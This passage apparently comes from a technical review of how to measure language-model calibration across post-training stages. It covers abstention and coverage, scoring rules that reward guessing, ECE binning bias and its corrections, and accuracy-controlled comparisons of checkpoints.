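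Researchers can also compare checkpoints at equal coverage by plotting accuracy-coverage curves. They rank each checkpoint's answers from most to least confident, then plot the accuracy of the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) applies the idea to models trained to abstain. For each model, it sets a confidence threshold on a competing method so that both answer the same share of questions, then compares their error rates. The two may still answer different questions, but here that difference is part of what the researcher wants to measure. An accuracy-coverage curve reflects both accuracy and how well confidence ranks the answers, but it doesn't measure calibration.

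Reporting coverage next to ECE takes one extra column. It doesn't correct the ECE for missing answers, but a reader who sees an ECE of 0.04 at 70% coverage and 0.05 at 98% will know not to conclude much from the difference. For most stage comparisons, the best main analysis probably uses forced answers under one prompt, with a check on the questions that all stages answered and coverage always reported.

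### Refusing is not the same as not knowing

How to score a missing answer depends on why the model didn't give one. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, separates epistemic abstention, where the model's confidence is too low, from safety refusal, where a policy rules out the natural answer. "I don't know" suggests low confidence, but a model asked for the lethal dose of a common drug may know the figure and decline to give it, so it would be wrong to record that refusal as zero confidence. Ravikumar recommends scoring safety refusals only on safety benchmarks, because they would otherwise distort measures of capability.

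Many grading schemes merge refusals, abstentions and unreadable answers. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 factual questions, using another model as the grader. The "not attempted" label covers refusals, admissions of ignorance and empty replies, but also some replies that contain a guess. One example in the grading instructions names two philosophers who might have proposed a thought experiment, and one of them is correct, but the reply counts as not attempted because it starts by admitting ignorance. *Composition Collapse* (2026) scores abstentions on real-world facts as wrong, along with any output that contains no extractable answer. That is reasonable for measuring whether a model can deliver the fact, but a change in a model's score between training stages could come from knowledge, caution or formatting.

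A reply can also refuse and answer at once, as in "I can't tell, but probably red". *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) studied refusals by models that take both images and text. Mixed replies made up 30.8% of one small model's output after SFT and 33.2% after ORPO, a preference-tuning method. Leaving them out didn't change the paper's main findings about refusal. In a calibration test, though, about a third of that model's results would depend on how the grader reads mixed replies.

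Sorting unanswered questions into safety refusals, admissions of ignorance, formatting failures and truncated responses helps researchers decide how to handle them. A larger token limit might fix truncation, and solved examples in the prompt may fix formatting, but neither will reduce refusals much.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, because any answer that might be right has a positive expected score and an abstention scores zero. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

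They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9.

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who select models by accuracy end up with models that guess. Reasoning training encourages guessing more directly, since it gives zero reward to both a wrong answer and no answer. But guessing more doesn't make a model miscalibrated if its confidence in the guesses is as low as their accuracy. The incentive first increases the share of questions the model answers, which changes its calibration score if the newly answered questions differ from the rest.

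Models differ greatly in how often they abstain. In the follow-up paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave four models the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. They report accuracy and a net score that subtracts a point for each error. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions below are calculated from those two figures. The last column shows accuracy when the prompt said that only right answers earn credit and asked for a best guess.

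| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among answered | Right when told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 72% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 53% | 50% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 51% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 55% | 46% |

Claude Opus 4.5 is 12 points behind GPT-5 when abstentions count as wrong, 2 points ahead when they are left out, and 4 points behind when both models guess instead of abstaining. If the 9 extra right answers per 100 questions that Claude gained by guessing all came from questions it had previously declined, it got about 27% of those questions right, compared with 55% of the questions it chose to answer. This suggests that it was less likely to be right on the questions it declined, but still knew something about them.

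The difference is larger between two of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models on the same benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions and got 22% right, while the older o4-mini abstained on 1% and got 24% right. Among answered questions, the newer model was right 46% of the time and the older one 24%. When Kalai and colleagues (2026) stated the scoring rule in the prompt, the newer model also became more accurate overall. Its slightly lower overall accuracy in the 2025 results therefore seems to have come from guessing less often.

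Leaving out abstentions can make a model that knows little look better than it is. Jackson and colleagues told models in the prompt that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. In their test, Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% of all questions right and GPT-5 got 39%. Setting aside partly correct answers, they got about 42% and 44% of the questions they attempted right, which shrinks the gap from 23 points to about 2. Penalizing wrong answers can produce odd rankings too. The test's main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so a model that abstained every time would have scored zero and ranked fourth of the 36 models.

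### Abstention after each training stage

The most detailed evidence by stage comes from *AbstentionBench*, which combines 20 datasets with questions that have no definite answer, such as math problems with information missing. Its main measure is abstention recall, the share of those questions on which the model abstains. Kirichenko and colleagues left out safety refusals. For the Tülu 3 checkpoints and their Llama 3.1 bases, the averages were:

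| Checkpoint | Accuracy, 8B | Abstention recall, 8B | Accuracy, 70B | Abstention recall, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| DPO | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| RLVR | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

DPO raised recall by 0.10 at both sizes, and RLVR lowered it by 0.02 at one size and 0.01 at the other. The gains may partly reflect familiarity, because Tülu 3's post-training data included the training portion of one of the benchmark's datasets. The judge that identified abstentions was an 8-billion-parameter model and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so the small drops are weak evidence that RLVR reduces recall.

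The paper's better-known result, that reasoning training reduces abstention by 24% on average, comes from two other reasoning models. Abstention recall fell from 0.66 to 0.46 between Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and a DeepSeek R1 model built on it, and from 0.71 to 0.43 between Qwen2.5 32B Instruct and s1.1, while accuracy rose in both pairs. The average drop is 24 percentage points, or roughly a third of the original recall. Both reasoning models are distilled, so the result doesn't measure the effect of RLVR.

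The token limit probably doesn't explain the drop. When Kirichenko and colleagues increased s1.1's reasoning allowance from 512 to 4,096 tokens, abstention got worse on one math dataset and didn't improve on another. The reasoning traces often expressed uncertainty that was missing from the final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally detect that a problem is unsolvable but don't indicate this in their responses.

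Later studies mostly agree about the direction. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models with their instruct versions. The instruct models did better at abstaining than at answering, mainly because of four of the six pairs, while the reasoning models did worse at abstaining than at answering. The difference between the two groups was clear, but it would also grow if the reasoning models were better at answering. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) varied only the reasoning setting of GPT 5.4 on robot-planning tasks and found that higher settings reduced abstention. Some of the effect may therefore come from reasoning at test time rather than from changed weights.

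Preference tuning has less predictable effects. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* reports that, after DPO, two sizes of the same model refused 31.1% and 40.4% of one type of prompt, while a model from another family refused 88.7%. It is therefore better to measure a checkpoint's coverage than to infer it from the training method.

Most of these results concern unanswerable questions, but calibration tests normally use questions with known answers. If reasoning training also makes a model less willing to abstain on these, the model can appear less well calibrated. Suppose further training makes the tuned model from the worked example answer all 1,000 questions exactly as it did when forced. A researcher who drops refusals would see its gap rise from 0.075 to 0.09, although its confidence and accuracy on each question have not changed.

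## Computing calibration error: bins, sample size and bias

ECE depends on how many answers researchers score and how they bin them, so two researchers can report different ECEs for the same answers. Errors from binning and sample size don't cancel when researchers subtract one checkpoint's ECE from another's, because the size of the errors depends on how widely a model's confidence varies, and training usually changes that.

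### Why a small test overstates the error

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.70. About 70 will be right, but by chance the number might be 66 or 73. Because ECE uses absolute gaps, it counts both results as error, so the model gets a positive ECE although its true calibration error is zero.

The observed accuracy in a bin of *k* answers varies around the true accuracy *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*k*). For a roughly normal distribution, the average absolute deviation is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. If *n* answers fill *M* bins equally and all have a confidence near *p*, the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model is

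$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ECE}] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{p(1-p)\,M}{n}}$$

With 1,000 answers split evenly into ten bins and confidence near 0.70, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of 0.80 × √(0.21/100) = 0.037. With confidence near 0.95, the expected ECE is 0.80 × √(0.0475/100) = 0.017. So if a base model is moderately confident and a tuned model is nearly certain, the base model's ECE can be 0.02 higher even when both are perfectly calibrated.

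The difference can be larger when the bins have equal widths instead of equal numbers of answers. If the tuned model's confidence stays close to 0.95, all 1,000 answers fall between 0.9 and 1, and its expected ECE is only 0.005. If the base model's confidence spreads evenly from 0.3 to 1, its answers fill seven bins and its expected ECE is 0.028. Because this bias raises the base model's ECE more, it can hide some of the harm that post-training is commonly thought to do to calibration.

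The bias is smaller when a model really is miscalibrated, because chance then rarely reverses the sign of a bin's gap between confidence and accuracy. The table assumes 1,000 answers split equally into ten bins, with the same overconfidence and an accuracy of 0.70 in every bin.

| True gap in every bin | Expected ECE | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| 0.02 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 0.05 | 0.056 | 0.006 |
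| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.000 |

A true rise from 0 to 0.02 would therefore appear as a rise of only 0.003, and a true rise from 0 to 0.10 as a rise of about 0.06.

Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, prove that the measured ECE is, on average, at least as large as the error the same bins would give with unlimited data. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that a similar bias arises when the gaps between confidence and accuracy are squared, and that it becomes negligible only if there are few bins relative to the number of answers.

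### Errors that cancel within a bin

Binning can also hide miscalibration. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.82 and gets 92% of them right, and another 100 with a confidence of 0.98 and gets 88% right. In a single bin from 0.8 to 1.0, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so the ECE is 0. With two bins, the first group is underconfident by 0.10 and the second overconfident by 0.10, so the ECE is 0.10.

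Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that the true binned calibration error never exceeds the unbinned error, and that for any choice of bins there is a case where the binned error is zero and the unbinned error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. In practice the gap is smaller. For an image classifier tested on ImageNet, the estimate with 15 bins was about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the error was at least twice that.

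Chance pushes ECE up and cancellation pushes it down, so a reported ECE can be above or below the true error. More bins reduce cancellation but leave fewer answers in each. Futami and Fujisawa find that the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of answers, so it only doubles when there are eight times as many answers. Their result assumes that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence.

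### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

Equal-width bins divide confidence into intervals of the same size, such as 0.1, while equal-mass bins each hold the same number of answers, so their edges depend on the model. Most of a tuned model's answers often fall in the top equal-width bin, where overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others.

The choice of bins can reverse a ranking. Suppose half of a tuned model's answers have a confidence of 0.91 and an accuracy of 0.93, and the other half have a confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.95. A single bin from 0.9 to 1 gives an ECE of 0.01, but equal-mass bins that separate the halves give 0.03. A base model that is overconfident by 0.02 everywhere would look worse calibrated than the tuned model with the single bin and better calibrated with the equal-mass bins.

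Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) measured the bias by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They fitted smooth curves to the confidence and accuracy of ten image classifiers, generated artificial test results from the curves, and compared the estimated error with the known true error. Equal-mass bins had less bias than equal-width bins for every binned method they tried. With equal-width bins and 200 answers, an estimate of 12% could come from a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on the distribution of confidence. These figures use a squared version of ECE, so they don't apply exactly to the usual version.

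*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a different reason for preferring equal-mass bins: equal-width bins leave few answers at low confidence on four-option questions. Sparse bins make a reliability diagram harder to interpret but affect ECE less, because a bin with four of 1,000 answers has a weight of only 0.004.

Neither equal-width nor equal-mass bins suit stated confidence well, because models tend to repeat a few round figures. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that the ECE of GPT-5.2's stated confidence on MMLU differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 equal-width bins. Equal-mass bins would have to arbitrarily split identical stated confidences of 95% between bins. Giving each distinct figure its own bin avoids both problems, as long as each figure occurs often enough.

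The number of bins matters little when the calibration error is large. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) recomputed ECE on a multilingual version of MMLU with 5 to 25 bins. With at least ten bins, Llama 3's ECE on languages other than English stayed between 22.8% and 23.3%, and the model was much better calibrated in English at every bin count.

### Correcting the bias

Kumar and colleagues estimate the bias by adding the same kind of chance variation a second time. For each bin, they draw simulated accuracies from a normal distribution centered on the observed accuracy, with the standard deviation expected for a bin of that size. They recompute ECE from these draws and subtract the average increase from the original ECE.

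This helps, but it removes only part of the bias for a well-calibrated model. If a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of 0.037, the second round of noise raises it to 0.037 × √2 = 0.052. Subtracting the difference of 0.015 leaves about 0.021. The table compares this model with a tuned one that is overconfident by 0.02, again with 1,000 answers in ten equally filled bins.

| Checkpoint | True gap | Expected ECE | After the correction |
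|---|---|---|---|
| Base, confidence and accuracy 0.70 | 0 | 0.037 | 0.021 |
| Tuned, confidence 0.95, accuracy 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.026 | 0.020 |

Plain ECE ranks the two models the wrong way round, and the correction brings them level. An older method from meteorology, which Kumar and colleagues analyze in detail, does better by working with squared gaps:

$$\sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\left[(\mathrm{conf}_m-\mathrm{acc}_m)^2-\frac{\mathrm{acc}_m(1-\mathrm{acc}_m)}{n_m-1}\right]$$

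Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m*, and the subtracted term is the squared gap that chance alone would produce. In the example, the result averages 0 for the base model and 0.0004 (0.02 squared) for the tuned one, so it ranks the two models correctly. Individual estimates can be negative, and researchers usually treat those as zero.

Roelofs and colleagues propose a different method, ECE-sweep, which increases the number of equal-mass bins as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. They tested it by choosing among three ways of correcting the confidence of ten image classifiers. Using ECE-sweep, they chose the best correction for seven classifiers, compared with three using ordinary ECE. The comparison may favor ECE-sweep, because they judged which correction was best from fitted curves in which accuracy always rises with confidence.

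That assumption is riskier for tuned language models. Roelofs and colleagues justify it for models trained to maximize the probability of the correct label, an objective similar to those of pretraining and SFT but not those of preference tuning or RLVR. In the cancellation example above, accuracy falls from 92% to 88% as confidence rises, so ECE-sweep would stop at one bin and give an error of zero. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECE-sweep for all its calibration measurements. Results like these are worth checking against ECE computed with a fixed number of bins.

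ECE-sweep also has more bias than the squared correction when a model is perfectly calibrated, but less bias in the realistic, miscalibrated cases that Roelofs and colleagues simulated. A stage comparison often includes one checkpoint of each type, so neither method is clearly better for both.

### Estimates without bins

Smooth ECE replaces the bins with a moving average. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), it averages the difference between outcome and confidence over answers with similar confidence, giving closer ones more weight. The method sets the width of the averaging window equal to the resulting calibration error, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a width. *ConfidenceBench* adds smoothed diagrams to its ten-bin ECE to avoid jumps at bin edges.

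Smooth ECE is most likely to change a ranking when many answers have confidences close to a bin edge. If a checkpoint's confidences drift from 0.89 to 0.91, ten-bin ECE may change abruptly, but smooth ECE will hardly change. However, smooth ECE averages over a wider neighborhood when a checkpoint is worse calibrated, so more errors can cancel. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) proposes smoothing ECE differently, by adding random noise to the logits, but the researcher still has to choose how much noise to add.

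*V-ECE* (2026) avoids the upward bias by using separate data to learn how to correct confidence. For the usual absolute error, the correction only has to identify whether the model is over- or underconfident at each level of confidence. If a tuned model is overconfident everywhere, the calculation reduces to mean confidence minus accuracy. Small benchmarks may have too few questions to split this way.

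Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022) explain why all these methods face the same trade-off in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*. They prove that ordinary ECE is equivalent to fitting a line in each bin to the test answers and measuring its distance from perfect calibration. Using too many bins overfits the test answers, as using too many parameters would in any model. They suggest choosing the number of bins by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the lines on part of the data and checks them on the rest. A researcher comparing training stages should use the same number of bins for every checkpoint, because otherwise the ECEs could differ only because the bin counts do.

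### How uncertain is a calibration error?

*A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) develops an interval for the squared version of ECE and compares it with the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the test answers many times, with repeats, and recomputes the score each time. When the true error was small, the bootstrap's 90% intervals contained it much less than 90% of the time. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the bootstrap interval ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which excludes zero and so suggests miscalibration, while the new method's interval ran from 0 to 8.3%.

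The same paper tests four language models on 100 MMLU questions about business ethics, using stated confidence and 20 bins. The models' ordinary ECEs were 37.3%, 13.9%, 9.0% and 7.2%, but only the first was significantly different from zero. If each bin held five answers, each with a 70% chance of being correct, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE of about 17%. Stated confidence usually falls into fewer bins, so the actual bias was probably smaller. The other three models may still be miscalibrated, since 100 questions are too few to tell. In the simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, reliably detecting an error of 2% required more than 10,000 answers.

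### Chosen-answer and all-option ECE

ECE on the chosen answer uses one confidence per question, while all-option ECE uses the confidence in every option. Suppose a model gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.90 and each of the three others 0.033, and its chosen answer is right 70% of the time. The gap between confidence and accuracy is then 0.20 for the chosen answer. Each of the other options is right 10% of the time, so its gap is 0.067. The all-option ECE is (0.20 + 3 × 0.067)/4 = 0.10, half the ECE on the chosen answer.

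| Confidences, with 70% of chosen answers right | Chosen-answer ECE | All-option ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 for the chosen option, 0.033 for each other | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 for every option, asked about separately | 0.20 | 0.65 |

No fixed factor converts between all-option ECE and ECE on chosen answers. If the tuned GPT-4 followed the first pattern, its all-option ECE of 0.074 would correspond to about 0.15 on chosen answers. The choice of score can also reverse a ranking within one study, since the two models in the table tie on one score and differ greatly on the other.

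Papers don't always make clear which kind of score they report. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their token-probability scores for MMLU as covering all four options, but the numbers look more like chosen-answer scores. On plain text, the tuned Gemma 3 4B got 57% of the questions right and has a Brier score of 0.381. Averaged over four options whose probabilities sum to at most 1, the squared error can't exceed 0.5 on a wrong answer or 0.25 on a right one, so the Brier score could be at most 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × 0.25 = 0.36. On chosen answers alone, a model that was certain every time would score 0.43, so 0.381 is possible. The increases they report can still be compared with each other, but probably not with the GPT-4 figures.

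### A procedure for comparing stages

A researcher comparing checkpoints can limit these problems as follows.

1. Before seeing the results, fix one binning rule for every checkpoint. Ten equal-mass bins on the chosen answer are a reasonable default for token probabilities on about 1,000 questions.
2. Calculate the difference in ECE with a paired bootstrap. Draw questions at random with repeats, keep both checkpoints' answers to each drawn question, rebuild the bins, and record the difference. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. For all-option ECE, keep all the options of a question together.
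3. Repeat the analysis with 5, 15 and 20 bins, with equal-width bins, and with the squared correction. If the sign of the difference changes, report the ranking as unsettled.
4. Report the change in mean confidence minus accuracy, with its own paired interval. This figure needs no bins and has no upward bias, although it misses errors that cancel across the whole test.

Pairing helps because the same questions tend to be hard for both checkpoints. If each ECE has a standard error of 0.015 and the two correlate at 0.6 across resamples, the standard error of their difference is 0.013, compared with 0.021 if the researcher resamples each checkpoint separately. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used a paired bootstrap to compare answers in the assistant's and user's turns, but their table comparing base and tuned models has no intervals.

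Some of the bias carries over to the paired bootstrap. Suppose a base model is perfectly calibrated and a tuned one is overconfident by 0.10, with the 1,000 answers and ten bins used above. The expected difference in ECE is about 0.06, but it falls to about 0.05 in the resamples because resampling adds a second round of noise to the base model's estimated ECE. An interval taken directly from these resamples tends to understate how much calibration worsened. Applying the squared correction within each resample reduces this problem, though intervals for nearly calibrated models remain unreliable.

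### Which published gaps are too large for binning to explain

Since *p*(1 − *p*) is at most 0.25, the formula for a perfectly calibrated model gives an upward bias of at most about 0.4√(*M*/*n*). With ten bins, this maximum is about 0.075 for 285 questions, 0.04 for 1,000 and 0.011 for MMLU's full test of about 14,000.

The clearest cases come from *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025), which compared seven base and tuned models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The base models had ECEs between 0.02 and 0.07, and the tuned models had ECEs between 0.33 and 0.66. The smallest rise in ECE was 0.27, while accuracy changed by no more than three points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, tuning raised the Gemma 3 models' mean confidence, which is calculated without bins, from around 40% to over 90%.

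Results from smaller tests are more mixed. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues probably used about 285 questions. On a test of that size, with ten equal-width bins, a perfectly calibrated model with confidence spread from 0.3 to 1 would have an expected ECE of about 0.05. The base models averaged 0.062, so much of their apparent error could be bias, in which case the average rise of 0.131 is an underestimate. But the rise for Llama 3.1 70B was only 0.022, which could be chance, because the standard error of its accuracy alone is about 0.024.

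*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports both large and small differences in ECE. On questions in Malagasy, SFT on the Alpaca instruction data raised the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.078 to 0.210. With label smoothing, which trains the model toward targets slightly below certainty, Mistral 7B's ECE went from 0.066 to 0.068, a change too small to interpret without a confidence interval.

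Tuning can also lower measured ECE by a large amount. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested eight pairs of models on recognizing what a user wants. Tuning raised ECE in five pairs and lowered it in three, including from 0.173 to 0.066 for Qwen2.5-7B. Binning probably didn't cause so large a drop, but the study used an approximate confidence measure for free text, and such measures can depend on wording.

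| Comparison | ECE before | ECE after | Could binning or chance explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, MMLU-Pro | 0.02 | 0.64 | No |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 0.06 | 0.33 | No |
| GPT-4, MMLU subset, all options | 0.007 | 0.074 | Very unlikely |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Malagasy questions | 0.078 | 0.210 | Unlikely, unless the test was very small |
| Qwen2.5-7B, intent classification | 0.173 | 0.066 | Unlikely, but the confidence measure might |
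| Llama 3.1 70B, MMLU, plain text | 0.057 | 0.080 | Yes |
| Mistral 7B, Malagasy questions, label smoothing | 0.066 | 0.068 | Yes |

Binning therefore can't explain the main finding that tuned models are often much more overconfident on multiple-choice questions. It does cast serious doubt on differences of two or three points measured on a few hundred questions, and on rankings of checkpoints that are all close to calibrated.

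## Separating calibration from accuracy

Post-training often changes how many questions a model gets right, and that alone can change its calibration error. Suppose a model answers every question with 85% confidence and gets 60% right, so its ECE is 0.25. Further training raises its accuracy to 70% and leaves its confidence at 85%. The ECE falls to 0.15. In general, a model with constant confidence *q* above its accuracy *a* has

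$$\mathrm{ECE} = q - a$$

so each point of accuracy removes a point of calibration error. The Brier score falls too, from 0.30 to 0.23.

The model is better calibrated by definition after this training, because its stated confidence of 85% is closer to its actual accuracy. But it has learned nothing about when it is likely to be wrong. This confound affects how we explain the improvement, so it matters whenever someone takes a lower ECE as evidence of better self-knowledge.

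In *Know When You're Wrong*, GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct and slightly lowered its ECE, to 0.135. The paper attributes the lower ECE to the accuracy gain rather than to any improvement in the model's confidence estimates. SFT on the same data gave an ECE of 0.034 and a higher AUROC, 0.879 compared with 0.809.

### How much accuracy explains

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough study of this confound, compares eight pairs of models or settings. Three pairs differ in size: Qwen2.5 (7B and 72B), Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family (20B and 120B). The other five compare the same weights with more and less reasoning: three sizes of Qwen3 with thinking on and off, and the two GPT-OSS models at high and low effort. None of the pairs compares training stages, but the same arithmetic applies to those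 comparisons.

Yang and colleagues tested the models on two sets of factual questions (FreshQA and TriviaQA) and three sets that need more reasoning (GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and part of LiveBench). They measured confidence as a stated percentage, as P(True), and as the share of ten sampled answers that matched the first.

Across the 40 combinations of pair and dataset, the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE had a correlation of −0.67, with a 95% interval from −0.81 to −0.45. The formula above predicts a negative correlation, but so does the idea that more capable models are better judges of their own answers. Individual cases are more informative. As with the PPO results discussed earlier, accuracy plus ECE equals mean confidence if a model is overconfident throughout, and is otherwise an upper limit on it. These are some of Yang and colleagues' results for stated confidence,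 with the sum added:

| Comparison | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 72B, MMLU-Pro | 49.0% to 71.6% | 0.448 to 0.230 | 93.8% to 94.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking off to on, MMLU-Pro | 70.9% to 85.6% | 0.251 to 0.126 | 96.0% to 98.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking off to on, FreshQA | 26.8% to 36.1% | 0.607 to 0.464 | 87.5% to 82.5% |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking off to on, FreshQA | 31.3% to 41.6% | 0.376 to 0.528 | 68.9% to 94.4% |

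The larger Qwen2.5 model has about half the ECE of the smaller one on MMLU-Pro, although both have an average stated confidence of about 94%. Thinking also halves Qwen3 8B's ECE on that test while slightly raising its confidence. On FreshQA, thinking lowers the same model's confidence, so accuracy explains only part of the improvement in ECE. Thinking makes Qwen3 32B more accurate but much worse calibrated, because its confidence rises by about 25 points.

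### Three accuracy-controlled comparisons

Yang and colleagues propose three ways to compare two models, A and B, at equal accuracy.

Instance-aligned calibration keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the set is

$$D_{\mathrm{IA}} = \{\, i : z_i^{(A)} = z_i^{(B)} \,\}$$

Both models have the same accuracy on this set by construction. The set retained a median of 78% of the questions and never less than 55%.

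Distribution-aligned calibration keeps every question but reweights the answers of the more accurate model, A, until its weighted accuracy equals B's. With accuracies *a*<sub>A</sub> and *a*<sub>B</sub>, the weights are

$$w_i = \begin{cases} a_B/a_A & \text{if A's answer is right} \\ (1-a_B)/(1-a_A) & \text{if A's answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The researcher then computes ECE or the Brier score with these weights.

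Candidate-aligned calibration puts both models' answers to a question into a pool *U*ᵢ and asks each model how likely every answer in the pool is to be correct. If *e*ᵢ(*s*) is a model's confidence in answer *s*, and *y*ᵢ(*s*) is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if not, the Brier version is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i |U_i|}\sum_i \sum_{s \in U_i} \bigl(e_i(s) - y_i(s)\bigr)^2$$

A ranking reverses when the model with the better raw score has the worse score after one of these adjustments. In the comparisons of small and large models, the reversal rate ranged from 0% to 53%, depending on the adjustment, the score and the measure of confidence. The 53% rate came from reweighting, with stated confidence and ECE. In the comparisons of thinking and non-thinking modes, the highest rate was 65%, for agreement among samples with the pooled answers. For stated confidence, the rate reached 60% with reweighting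 and 50% with matched questions.

Averaged over all methods, the two kinds of comparison differ less:

| Comparison | Reversals on factual questions | Reversals on reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Small and large models | 35.2% | 37.0% |
| Less and more reasoning | 33.3% | 45.2% |

Some reversals are noise, because a small gap easily changes sign. Of 720 comparisons, 265 showed a reversal, and 122 of those persisted in at least 95% of bootstrap samples. Reversals were much less common when the two accuracies differed by less than 10 points.

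Yang and colleagues conclude that raw scores often mix confidence quality with accuracy, and they recommend the reweighted score as the default. Their conclusion is well supported, but the recommendation has a serious problem.

### Reweighting makes a calibrated model look overconfident

Suppose model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and gets 80% right, so it is perfectly calibrated. Model B has a confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.6, so it is overconfident by 0.1. The formula brings A's accuracy down to 0.6 by giving each right answer a weight of 0.75 and each wrong answer a weight of 2, but A's confidence is still 0.8.

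| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, as tested | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B, as tested | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| A, reweighted to B's accuracy | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B, reweighted to A's accuracy | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

After reweighting, B has a calibration error of 0.1 and A has 0.2, which counts as a ranking reversal. But A had no calibration error before reweighting. Reweighting created its entire error by doubling the weight of A's mistakes while leaving its confidence unchanged. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of target accuracy. If the researcher instead raises B's accuracy to 0.8, A's error is 0 and B's is 0.1.

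Yang and colleagues state that the weights assume confidence on right answers, and on wrong ones, stays comparable when accuracy shifts. A calibrated model normally violates this assumption when questions get harder. Suppose it gives 80 questions a confidence of 0.9 and gets 72 right, and gives 20 a confidence of 0.4 and gets 8 right, for an accuracy of 0.8. On a harder test with 40 questions of the first kind and 60 of the second, its accuracy would fall to 0.6 and its ECE would still be zero. Reweighting the original answers to an accuracy of 0.6 gives an ECE of 0.15.

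Forecasting researchers know this problem well. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma* why judging forecasts only on cases with a certain outcome discredits good forecasters. They simulated an ideal forecast and one with a large constant upward bias. Over all cases, the ideal forecast had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the biased one 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the biased forecast had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. Weighting a score by the outcome has the same effect, because it rewards forecasters for shifting their probabilities toward the heavily weighted outcomes. Model A would improve its reweighted Brier score from 0.28 to 0.24 by stating 0.6 instead of 0.8, although this would worsen its actual Brier score from 0.16 to 0.20.

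The problem is smaller when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Lerch and colleagues likewise found that the ideal forecast still scored better than the others when outcomes were highly predictable. Language models' confidence usually separates right answers from wrong ones much less well.

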